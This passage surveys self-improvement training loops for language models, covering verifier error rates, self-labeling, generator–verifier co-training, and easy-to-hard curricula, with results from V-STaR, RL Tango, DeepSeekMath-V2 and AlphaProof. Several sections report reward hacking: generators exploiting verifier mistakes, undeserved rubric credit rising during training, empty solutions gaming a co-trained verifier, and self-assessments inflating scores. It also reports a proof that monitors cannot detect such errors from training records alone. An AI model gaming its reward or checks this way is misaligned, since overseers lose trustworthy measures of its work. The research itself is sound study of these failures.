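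If sharpening only makes existing answers easier to reach, better sampling from the untrained model should give similar gains. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) discusses a sampling method by Karan and Du that raises each answer's probability to a power, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Squaring the probabilities in the example would increase the B answer's share from 40% to 82%. The method reached reasoning accuracy competitive with strong reinforcement learning, without any training.

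### When the verifier makes mistakes

The damage from a verifier's mistakes depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and the generator makes 1,000 attempts at a problem it solves 20% of the time. The verifier accepts 180 of the 200 correct solutions and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so about 69% of the accepted solutions are correct.

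On a problem with a solve rate of 2%, the same verifier keeps 18 of the 20 correct solutions and 98 of the 980 wrong ones. Only about 16% of the kept solutions are correct, because the verifier has the same error rates as before but many more wrong solutions to reject. For half of the kept solutions to be correct, it would have to accept fewer than 2% of the wrong ones.

Training on this data may still help, since 16% correct is better than 2%. If the verifier's mistakes are random, repeated rounds can correct for them. Each idealized round multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong solutions by 0.9/0.1, or 9, so three rounds would raise the solve rate from 2% to 16%, then 62%, then 94%. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning. In its theoretical model, learning improves the solve rate as long as the verifier accepts correct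 solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones, and random mistakes mainly slow learning down. The paper's experiments with a small Qwen model on Python problems showed the same threshold.

A verifier's mistakes are often systematic. If it accepts the same wrong solutions every time, another round of filtering removes none of them, and the share of correct solutions stays at 16%. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the generator can learn to trigger may cause learning to stall or collapse.

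The verifier in this example is also better than many real ones. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions. Even if it accepted every correct solution, filtering would raise the share of correct solutions from 20% to only about 23%.

Rejecting correct solutions does more harm when there are few of them. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used learned verifiers to discard a model's unpromising solutions before it finished them. With 32 finished solutions per problem, one type of verifier reduced coverage by 3 points on the easiest MATH problems and 24 points on the hardest, compared with sampling without a verifier. The experiment did not retrain the model, but a training loop that discards its only correct solutions to a hard problem cannot learn from them.

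### One model as generator and verifier

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested how much a model can improve using only its own judgments and unlabeled problems. They used Knights-and-Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. Bob can't be telling the truth, because then Ann would be a knight who had lied. So Bob is a knave, and Ann, who told the truth about him, is a knight. Each added person doubles the number of combinations, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight.

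In the basic version, the model writes eight solutions to each puzzle and judges each solution 16 times. A solution is accepted as correct if at least 60% of its judgments are favorable, rejected as wrong if at least 60% are unfavorable, and otherwise left out of training. The model then trains on pairs of one accepted and one rejected solution using direct preference optimization, which makes the accepted solution more probable relative to the rejected one.

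Qi and colleagues compared the basic loop with three more elaborate versions. In the feedback version, the verifier comments on a solution, the generator revises it, and a rejected draft is paired with its accepted revision. Another version repeats the basic loop for three rounds on the same puzzles. The curriculum version trains first on puzzles with two or three people, then on puzzles with four or five, while all the others train only on puzzles with two or three. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles that Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, solved in a single attempt.

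| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Feedback | 75.8 | 46.4 | 17.1 | 42.2 |
| Three rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Curriculum | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| True labels, one round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| True labels, curriculum | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

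All four versions clearly beat the untrained model, including on puzzles larger than any in their training sets. On puzzles with six to eight people, the curriculum doubled accuracy from 10.3% to 20.6%, but true labels raised it to 28.2%. In the fairest comparisons, which match the number of training stages, training on the model's own labels scored about 6 points lower than training on true labels after one round and 8.5 points lower with a curriculum.

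The differences among the more elaborate versions are less certain because 44.1% and 44.8% are the best results from four acceptance thresholds tried in the final round. Other thresholds gave results as low as 40.4% and 40.1%.

True labels mattered most in the final round. A round with the model's own labels followed by a round with true labels reached 53.2%, about as good as using true labels throughout. Switching from true labels to the model's own reached 48.0% at best.

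Model size made a large difference. The 12B model rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with feedback, almost matching the 53.6% it reached with true labels. However, that comparison used only one round of true labels, and a second stage had added almost 7 points for the 4B model. The 1B model rose only from 7.8% to 8.4% at best with feedback, compared with 12.5% with true labels, and some thresholds made it worse.

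The verifiers' mistakes help explain this. Qi and colleagues gave each model 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions to judge. The 4B model accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones, a small but useful difference. The 1B model accepted 16 and 15, which is close to guessing. After one round of training, the 4B model accepted 31 correct solutions and only 9 wrong ones, so its verification had improved along with its generation. In a sample of 100 solutions by the 4B model, one revision fixed 27 wrong solutions but spoiled 12 correct ones. For the 1B model, the fixes and new errors nearly canceled out.

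The gains look like sharpening. Over three rounds, the 4B model's pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but its pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. The loop exceeded the single-attempt ceiling but barely raised the coverage ceiling, measured at 32 attempts.

Results on ordinary benchmarks were weaker. Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on its own judgments of 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs and other questions without checkable answers. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, but fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. Doubling the training data to 40,000 samples helped little and lowered some scores. Qi and colleagues think the model could not reliably judge open-ended solutions, but they acknowledge that the training problems may also have differed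 too much from the test problems, and they could not separate the two explanations without an answer key.

Qwen2.5-7B showed a larger shortfall on the puzzles, reaching 19.4% with its own labels and 30.6% with true ones, so the problem is not specific to Gemma. Qi and colleagues do not claim that their results show the limit of self-improvement in general. They deliberately excluded code interpreters, other models and stronger verifiers, and they trained on fixed batches of solutions rather than updating the model as it generated new ones. They also trained no model larger than 12B, so their results don't show whether the advantage of true labels would disappear at larger sizes.

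## Training the verifier along with the generator

A learned verifier works best on solutions that resemble its training data. As the generator improves, its solutions change, and a fixed verifier has to judge mistakes unlike those in its training data. Training also steers the generator toward whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong solutions. Several loops therefore retrain the verifier as the generator improves.

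### Why a fixed verifier wears out

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze a generator that trains against a fixed verifier. Let p be the share of its solutions that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted solutions that are actually wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct solution, the solve rate is p(1 − q), but training only rewards the generator for raising p. Suppose p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%. The average reward goes up, yet the solve rate falls from 45% to 42%. Writing ṗ and q̇ for the speeds at which p and q change, the solve rate falls whenever

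p · q̇ > (1 − q) · ṗ

The left side is the loss of correct solutions as wrong ones make up more of the accepted set, and the right side is the gain in correct solutions from higher acceptance overall. Wrong solutions can also spread faster as their share grows, because the generator trains on its own accepted samples and each increase in that share makes similar errors more likely.

The training record alone cannot reveal whether the verifier is accepting wrong solutions. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in a case where every accepted solution is correct and a case where some are wrong, the solutions, rewards and parameter updates are also the same. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can tell the two cases apart from this record, and that no correction based on it can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct solutions. This worst-case result assumes no knowledge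 of what the errors look like. They propose auditing some accepted solutions, using true labels from outside the loop, and correcting the training direction with those labels. In their experiment with a language model, correctness fell while the reward rose, and the correction reversed this.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how a verifier becomes less reliable as a generator trains against it. A language model checked answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria, and its judgments served as the reward. A panel of reference judges marked the same answers separately. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. On medical questions, the verifier's rate of undeserved credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The pattern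 was the same for generators of three sizes. A generator trained against a stronger verifier was still improving at the last checkpoint, so how quickly a verifier becomes unreliable depends partly on how good it was at the start.

Retraining the verifier helps only if it learns from the current generator's solutions, especially wrong ones it would otherwise accept, with labels more reliable than its own verdicts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a generator and verifier that merely adapt to each other may settle on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to spot.

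### Learning from discarded solutions

STaR throws away every wrong solution. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses them to help train a verifier. In each of three rounds, the generator writes 16 solutions to every training problem, and an answer key or a set of unit tests labels each one. All the solutions go into the verifier's training set, but only the correct ones go into the generator's.

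The verifier then trains with direct preference optimization on pairs of one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem. A problem with 4 correct and 12 wrong solutions gives 48 possible pairs. A solution's score is the probability that the trained verifier assigns to it. For a new problem, the generator writes 64 solutions and the system returns the one with the highest score.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. V-STaR was 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate in mathematics, and 4 to 12 points more accurate in programming, than a STaR-style loop or a verifier trained once on the first generator's solutions. The comparison with the STaR-style loop is uneven, because V-STaR chose from 64 attempts while the other loop had only one. V-STaR also beat a fairer control that collected the same total number of solutions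 in a single round, which suggests that a better generator's mistakes make better training data for the verifier. A fourth round on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, added only 0.3 points.

In V-STaR, the generator improves the verifier, but the verifier has no effect on the generator's training. Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier to choose the generator's training data on MBPP. They sampled 64 solutions per problem, removed the wrong ones with the tests, and trained the generator only on the eight correct solutions that the verifier scored highest. This brought no substantial gain, as the verifier could only choose among solutions that had already passed the tests. The verifier in V-STaR therefore raises the ceiling set by the system's ability to pick a good answer, but does not change the generator's coverage. The labels come entirely from answer keys and tests that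 people supplied.

### Code and tests that check each other

In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried to do without those tests. In their system, Sol-Ver, Llama 3.1 8B writes about 103,000 problems inspired by human-written code snippets, then writes programs and unit tests for them. For each test, the model chooses an input and reasons several times about what the program should return. The most common result becomes the expected output. Sol-Ver also selects tests with varied outputs, because a program that always returns "True" would pass a set of tests that all expect "True".

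An interpreter runs the programs on the tests. If at least one program passes every test for a problem, Sol-Ver assumes that the program and the tests are correct. It rejects programs that fail those tests, and any other expected outputs the model proposed for the same inputs. The model first trains on the accepted programs and tests, then on pairs of accepted and rejected ones. Lin and colleagues ran three rounds.

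| Measure (%) | MBPP, before | MBPP, after | LiveCodeBench, before | LiveCodeBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in one attempt | 38.6 | 41.0 | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| Expected outputs predicted correctly | 42.7 | 51.8 | 20.1 | 41.5 |
| Wrong programs that pass the model's tests | 12.8 | 9.6 | 20.8 | 18.6 |

The model improved in both roles, but the table doesn't show that better tests led to better code. In the first round, the labels came from tests written by the untrained model. That round produced 2.2 of the 2.4 points gained in programming on MBPP and 7.7 of the 9.0 points on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. The improved tests in later rounds could account for only a small part of the gain. Lin and colleagues did not run a loop with a fixed test writer, so we can't say how much the improved tests contributed.

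Lin and colleagues' experiments show how much the labels matter. The untrained model's tests were so poor that using them to choose among its programs lowered accuracy on MBPP from 38.6% to 35.0%. Requiring a program to pass every test made the labels more reliable, but left only 45% of the problems usable in the first round. Accepting programs that passed only some of the tests doubled the number of training pairs, but accuracy on MBPP was 36.0%, compared with 40.8% under the strict rule.

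Agreement also fails as a check when the code and the tests share a mistake. One problem asked for a function that returns the greatest common divisor of two numbers as text, in the form "GCD(8, 7) = 1". In the first round, the model's tests expected the bare number 1. A program that ignored the formatting instruction in the same way would have passed, and both would have entered the training set as correct. By the third round, the tests had the right format. But running a program shows only what it returns. The expected output still comes from the model, so Sol-Ver's labels ultimately depend on agreement between the model's own code and tests.

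Some mathematics loops use a majority vote in a similar way. The generator answers a problem many times, and its most common answer stands in for the answer key. In *CoVerRL* (2026), the verifier learns to tell majority answers from minority ones, then helps filter out wrong answers that the generator gives consistently. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) found that letting the model judge its candidate answers beat the plain vote by more than 5 points at best when the vote was badly split, but made almost no difference otherwise. Their method trains the verifier on problems where nearly all attempts agree, since those labels are usually right, and relies on it where the attempts disagree. Across six benchmarks, pass@1 was on average 9.8 points higher than with the vote alone, and pass@16 was 18.7 points higher. But training on the vote alone lowers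 pass@k over time, so the pass@16 gain doesn't measure how far the model rose above its starting coverage.

### Both roles under reinforcement learning

*RL Tango* (2025) uses reinforcement learning and known answers to train both the generator and the verifier. The generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writes solutions in numbered steps. The verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, judges every step and then the whole solution.

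The generator receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The verifier adds a smaller reward for each step, positive if it judges the step correct and negative if not. In a five-step solution, each step is worth +0.2 or −0.2. The training algorithm normalizes the two kinds of reward separately and combines them, lowering the weight on step rewards from 0.1 to 0.001 during training. The step rewards therefore guide early learning, but the generator later earns little extra reward by exploiting the verifier's mistakes.

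The verifier earns a reward when its overall verdict matches the answer key, plus a bonus for correct formatting, without any labels for individual steps. The idea is that a verifier has to find the faulty step to reach the right verdict reliably, and this seems to work. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in competition mathematics, the trained verifier scored 43.9, compared with 32.6 for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model.

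Most of the generator's early solutions were wrong, so the verifier quickly learned to earn a high reward by rejecting everything. *RL Tango* fixed this by weighting correct and wrong solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency, so that the rarer kind counts more. If wrong solutions outnumber correct ones by nine to one, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one. The verifier also trains alone for 40 steps before its judgments begin to affect the generator. After that, it updates once for every three generator updates.

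After 200 generator steps, the co-trained generator averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for one trained by reinforcement learning with the answer key alone. Both started from the same model, which scored 25.8%. On AIME 2025, the co-trained generator solved six of 30 problems and the other solved three, too few to mean much on their own. Accuracy also rose from 57.6% to 61.1% on four benchmarks outside mathematics. The loop passed the ceiling of ordinary training for the same number of generator steps, but it needed extra computation to run and train the verifier.

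To test whether both roles had to learn, the experimenters froze each in turn, using a smaller model and the simple task of joining the last letters of a list of words. With the generator frozen, the verifier soon stopped improving because it ran out of new kinds of mistakes to learn from. With the verifier frozen, the generator made no progress for 20 steps and finished worse than a generator trained without any verifier. Training both gave the best results. This is the most direct evidence here that co-training helps, but the frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, so the experiment shows the harm a bad verifier can do without testing whether a good one would have become less useful as training continued.

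Training the two roles together can also create incentives that neither would have alone. *V_1* (2026), which trains a model to judge its own code, warns of a loop in which the generator starts writing empty solutions and the verifier earns a high reward because they are easy to recognize as wrong. *V_1* takes its labels from ground-truth tests, while *RL Tango* takes them from the answer keys to 455,000 mathematics problems. *RL Tango*'s generator had also learned to write step-by-step solutions from examples by the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct before the loop began.

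### Grading proofs without an answer key

None of this works for proofs in ordinary language, which usually have no final answer to compare with a key. A proof checker such as Lean can verify proofs exactly, but only if the generator writes them in a formal language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a verifier to check ordinary proofs. DeepSeek had kept learned reward models out of R1-Zero's training for fear of reward hacking, so the team designed much of the system to keep this verifier's judgments reliable.

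They began with 17,503 competition problems that asked for proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound one with minor errors or gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any errors, and gives a score of its own. Writing s for the expert's score and s′ for the verifier's, its reward is

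R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

provided the output has the required format. If the expert gave 0.5 and the verifier gives 1, the reward is 0.5.

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 receives the full reward even if the error it describes doesn't exist. To fix this, experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from these grades to check whether the reported errors are real and justify the score. The meta-verifier's rating then multiplies the verifier's reward, so a correct score supported by invented errors can earn nothing. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores remained as accurate as before. The verifier was trained to raise this rating, though, so the increase may somewhat overstate the improvement in the analyses.

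The verifier's score for a proof then becomes the generator's reward. Shao and colleagues noticed that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof followed by an analysis and score of its own, and receives

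R = 0.76 · R_proof + 0.24 · R_self

R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_self is high if the generator's own score is close to the verifier's and its analysis holds up under meta-verification. For example, a perfect proof that the generator correctly scores as perfect gets a reward of 1. A fundamentally flawed proof gets 0.24 if the generator scores it correctly and describes the flaw accurately, and 0 if the generator scores it as perfect. The generator therefore maximizes its reward by finding and fixing errors before submitting the proof, and reporting any that remain.

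In each iteration, Shao and colleagues first train the verifier. They then train the generator, which starts as a copy of the verifier, to write proofs that the verifier scores. From the second iteration on, the verifier starts from a model that can both write and verify proofs, which they produce by fine-tuning on selected outputs from the previous iteration. The verifier stays ahead of the generator by training on the generator's latest proofs, which must first be labeled.

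At first, experts supplied the labels, with the verifier's analyses pointing them to possible errors. As the proofs became harder to check, Shao and colleagues automated the process:

1. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times, independently.
2. Whenever an analysis reports an error, the model checks that analysis several times through meta-verification. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
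3. If enough valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, that score becomes its label.
4. If no reported error survives the checks, the proof gets a label of 1. Any remaining proof goes to an expert or drops out of the dataset.

Repeated analysis makes these labels more reliable than a single verdict. If the verifier detects a certain flaw in 20% of its analyses, one analysis will probably miss it, but at least one of 16 independent analyses will catch it 97% of the time. Training on the labels then makes the verifier more likely to detect such flaws in a single analysis. This resembles expert iteration, with repeated checking in place of tree search. However, repeated checking can't reveal a flaw that the verifier never detects.

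In the last two iterations, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no rate of agreement. All the labels ultimately depend on the experts, because the models that produced the later labels had learned from expert scores of the early proofs and analyses.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human participant scored 90. Both results required a lot of computation at test time. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analyzed each one 64 times. It then paired the 64 best proofs with eight analyses each and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if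 a proof passed all 64 analyses.

Experts graded the final proofs for both competitions, and also those for the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs in the other tests. In one, on 91 in-house problems, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In another, on problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO, repeated revision improved its proofs. The generator was trained to satisfy verifiers from the same loop, which gives it an advantage over other models in comparisons that this verifier grades.

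The expert grades show that the whole system can write very good proofs, but they don't isolate what co-training contributed. Shao and colleagues report results only for the final model, with no scores by iteration and no comparison with a loop whose verifier stayed fixed. They also don't measure the base model's coverage on the same problems, so we can't tell whether the loop exceeded that ceiling.

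A fixed verifier can be useful to a generator it did not train with. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, used the finished DeepSeekMath-V2, without updating it, to score proofs by a 30-billion-parameter model. During this stage, the model's score on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench rose from 25.2% to 38.1%, but its score on the easier half barely changed. The stage also included practice in repairing failed proofs and repeated training on rare successes, so the gain can't be attributed to the verifier alone. To stop the generator from earning reward through formatting tricks, the developers replaced malformed responses with a harmless default before the verifier scored them. All of the model's reinforcement learning took only 200 steps, which may have been too few for a strong verifier to stop being useful.

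### Learning to verify from a reference solution

Answer keys can teach a verifier to reject a wrong solution, but not to explain what is wrong with it. DeepSeek relied on experts to judge the explanations. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* uses reference solutions instead. A model that can't find the flaw in a solution by itself can often find it when given a correct solution to compare it with.

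The method uses two copies of a model, Qwen3-8B in the main experiments, as a teacher and a student. Both receive a problem and an attempted solution, but only the teacher also receives the reference solution. The student writes a verdict and an explanation, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward the teacher's. Training also rewards the student when its verdict matches the answer key. After training, the student checks solutions without a reference solution.

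One test problem asks how many triples (a, b, c) of whole numbers from 1 to 5 make (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) not divisible by 4. The answer is 48. The untrained verifier accepted a solution that gave 14. It rejected another that gave 54, but its explanation then calculated 54 as the correct count and endorsed the answer. The trained verifier rejected both solutions, and its explanation correctly identified that the second had overlooked cases where some of the sums are even.

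The first experiments left the generator unchanged and let it revise its solutions for up to 20 rounds using the verifier's comments. On the science questions that Qwen3-8B found hardest, accuracy was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% with the untrained verifier, and 21.0% with the trained one. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, because the generator barely improved when it revised with the untrained verifier's feedback. On hard mathematics problems, final accuracy with the trained verifier was up to twice that with the untrained one.

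The experimenters also tried a version of DeepSeek's meta-verification, with GPT-5.2 grading the verifier's comments, and found little effect. This is weak evidence against the approach because GPT-5.2 replaced DeepSeek's own meta-verifier, which was trained on expert grades, and the verifier was a much smaller model.

They then used the verifier's feedback to train the generator, which standard reinforcement learning had stopped improving. This is the experiment from the first section. The reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the key, so a mistaken comment can mislead the generator but can't make a wrong answer count as correct. First-draft accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems, a 30% relative gain, and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same number of extra steps of standard reinforcement learning brought no improvement.

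The generator made most of this gain even without the trained verifier. In a control experiment, it commented on its own drafts, with no special training in verification and no reference solutions. Its first-draft accuracy, averaged over both groups of problems, rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, while the generator that learned from the trained verifier's comments reached 31.2%. Practice in revising therefore seems to account for about four-fifths of the improvement. The trained verifier mattered more when the generator could keep revising at test time. After 20 rounds of revision, accuracy was 43.3% with the trained verifier and 39.4% with the generator's own comments.

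These experiments also don't include a mutual loop, because the verifier stays frozen while the generator trains, and the generator goes through only one such phase. The paper proposes continuing the cycle by training the next verifier on the improved generator's harder mistakes, but does not test this. Each new verifier would still need the dataset's reference solutions and final answers, since all the labels in this method come from them.

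## From solved problems to harder ones

If a loop keeps reusing the same problems, the model soon has nothing left to learn from them. To keep improving, it needs problems slightly harder than those it has just learned to solve.

### Why easier problems help with harder ones

Suppose problems differ only in their number of steps, and a model gets each step right with the same probability a, whatever happened on the other steps. Its solve rate on an n-step problem is then aⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows.

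| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

At 50% accuracy per step, 16 attempts at a five-step problem have about a 40% chance of including a correct one, so the loop has some correct solutions to train on. For a ten-step problem, the chance is less than 2%. If training on the five-step solutions raises accuracy to 80% per step, the chance for a ten-step problem rises to 84%, and the loop can start learning from those problems too.

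The starting model solved 20-step problems once in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts at one would almost certainly have failed. Once accuracy reaches 95% per step, the model solves 36% of them in a single attempt. The loop has then passed the starting model's coverage ceiling for any practical number of attempts, although each round only reinforced solutions the model had already produced. The loop works only if harder problems reuse the steps of easier ones, if there are enough problems of intermediate difficulty, and if the solutions used for training are mostly correct.

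*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration that a loop can work its way up through a fixed collection of statements. Polu and colleagues used a language model that writes formal proofs. They built artificial inequalities of increasing depth by combining simpler ones, and mixed them with theorems from mathlib, a library of human-written formal mathematics. The model searched for proofs, trained on the ones it found and searched again. It eventually proved only six inequalities at the sixth level of depth, but it did so without having seen a proof at that level.

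### Learning longer sums without a verifier

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues studied the process in tasks where they could set the difficulty exactly. Most of their models had only 14 million parameters and no pretraining. In the main task, the model adds numbers written backwards, so 27 + 15 = 42 becomes 72 + 51 = 24. The carry then moves in the direction the model writes, and each new digit depends only on two input digits and a carry.

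The model first trains on 2 million correct sums with up to 16 digits per number. In each round, it answers 50,000 new sums that are one digit longer, then trains on its own answers together with all the earlier data. No verifier checks the answers, and the loop doesn't need one here because the model already gets most sums right when they are one digit longer than those it has trained on. After repeated rounds, the model reached near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums. The paper's abstract describes this as going from 10 digits to 100, but the experiment that the paper reports in detail starts from 16.

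Lee and colleagues scored one greedy answer per sum, so they did not measure coverage. But if the starting model had to guess even 20 digits of a 100-digit sum, it would get them all right about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Sharpening alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain.

Other tasks needed a filter to remove wrong answers.

| Task | Correct examples at the start | Filter | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
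| Addition, digits reversed | Up to 16 digits | None | 100 digits |
| Copying or reversing a string | Up to 10 symbols | None | Over 120 symbols |
| Ordinary addition | Up to 10 digits | Length | 70 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | Up to 5 × 5 digits | Length and vote | 9 × 9 digits |
| Shortest path through a maze | Up to 9 moves | Vote | 30 moves |

Ordinary addition is harder because the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that starts at the last digit. Without a filter, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. Many of the wrong answers were too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers that were noticeably shorter than the longest in the same batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% for sums of up to 70 digits.

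For multiplication, they also trained five copies of the model from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. When multiplying five-digit numbers by six-digit numbers, the copies were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. After seven rounds, a model trained without filters solved 13.7% of problems multiplying two six-digit numbers, while a model trained with both filters solved nearly all of them.

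The maze task allowed a comparison with an exact check, because a program can confirm that every move follows an existing passage and that the path ends in the right place. Training on answers that passed this check worked about as well as training on answers that three models agreed on. Checking only the end of the path worked less well than checking the moves. Similarly, an answer key can miss faulty reasoning.

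### Errors passed upward

When a model labels its own training data, mistakes on problems of one length can cause more mistakes at the next. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. To see how many errors would start one, they added wrong answers to the training data for reversed addition, ran five more rounds and measured accuracy. The model tolerated errors up to a certain level, beyond which its accuracy crashed.

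The model's natural mistakes were usually missing digits or digits off by one, mostly near the end of the answer. Artificial errors of these kinds did more damage than random numbers of the right length. This fits the earlier finding that a verifier's systematic mistakes do more harm than its random ones.

A model that had been through 20 rounds tolerated more errors than one that had been through five. It could memorize its own wrong answers and still add longer numbers correctly, as if it treated those answers as exceptions. But models that got fewer than 98% of sums right one digit beyond their training got worse when trained on more of their own answers.

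The designers' knowledge of the tasks also helped prevent avalanches. They knew that longer sums are harder, could generate as many sums of any length as they liked, and chose how much longer to make them each round. In multiplication, going straight from five-by-five to six-by-six problems worked poorly, so they lengthened one number at a time, starting with a short second number. The length filter also relies on knowing that harder problems have longer answers.

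Lee and colleagues also found that the model could go further beyond its training data after each round, so it could take on several new lengths at once. In multiplication, a faster schedule reached ten-by-ten problems in 19 rounds instead of 41. For addition and copying, however, they chose the new lengths by testing the model against the true answers, which a loop without answers to the harder problems could not do. They acknowledge that real problems rarely have a measure of difficulty as clear as length.

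### A million problems and a proof checker

Mathematics in general has no such measure. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, uses a collection of problems so large and varied that some are likely to be at a useful level at any stage of training. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that a version of its Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues later described the system in the Nature paper *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). Nature Asia's press release about the paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a total of 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each original problem.

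Translation errors do less harm here than they would in a dataset with an answer key. Chen and Jiang (2026) point out in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* that a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Lean checks the proof against the statement as written, so a mistranslation can't make an invalid proof count as correct.

AlphaProof builds a proof one step at a time. Lean keeps a list of what remains to be proved and, after each step, either updates the list or rejects the step. This gives AlphaProof something close to the perfect simulator that a board game provides. A neural network suggests steps and estimates how many more the proof will need, while a tree search adapted from AlphaZero explores the promising steps. If a step splits the goal into several parts, the search begins with the part that looks hardest. Each successful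 proof or disproof becomes training data for the network.

According to Chen and Jiang, the system favors problems that AlphaProof has never solved or solves only some of the time, and it spends more search on those AlphaProof repeatedly fails to solve. The choice of problems therefore changes as the network improves, and nobody has to rank 80 million statements by difficulty.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system, solved a fourth problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

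AlphaProof also had a lot of outside information. Before the loop began, its network had trained on code, mathematical text and human-written proofs from mathlib. People had written the million original problems, and Lean checked every proof. But most of the 80 million statements came without proofs, so the system had to search for its own.

Formal provers have advanced a great deal since then. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two later systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. AxiomProver has also solved open research problems.

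### Training on variants of one problem

Even a large collection may have nothing close enough to a particular hard problem. During the Olympiad, AlphaProof therefore generated variations of the contest problems and trained on its proofs of these variations until it found a full solution.

Chen and Jiang explain AlphaProof's procedure, called test-time reinforcement learning. A language model writes many variants of the target problem. Some are simpler, some are more general, and others apply the same idea to a different mathematical object. AlphaProof then starts from its fully trained network and runs its usual loop only on the variants and the target, which can take days.

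This can help because an easier version with an extra assumption may be solvable, and its proof may contain a step that the original also needs. Lean checks proofs of the variants as it would for any other statement, so the system can create intermediate problems without needing their answers.

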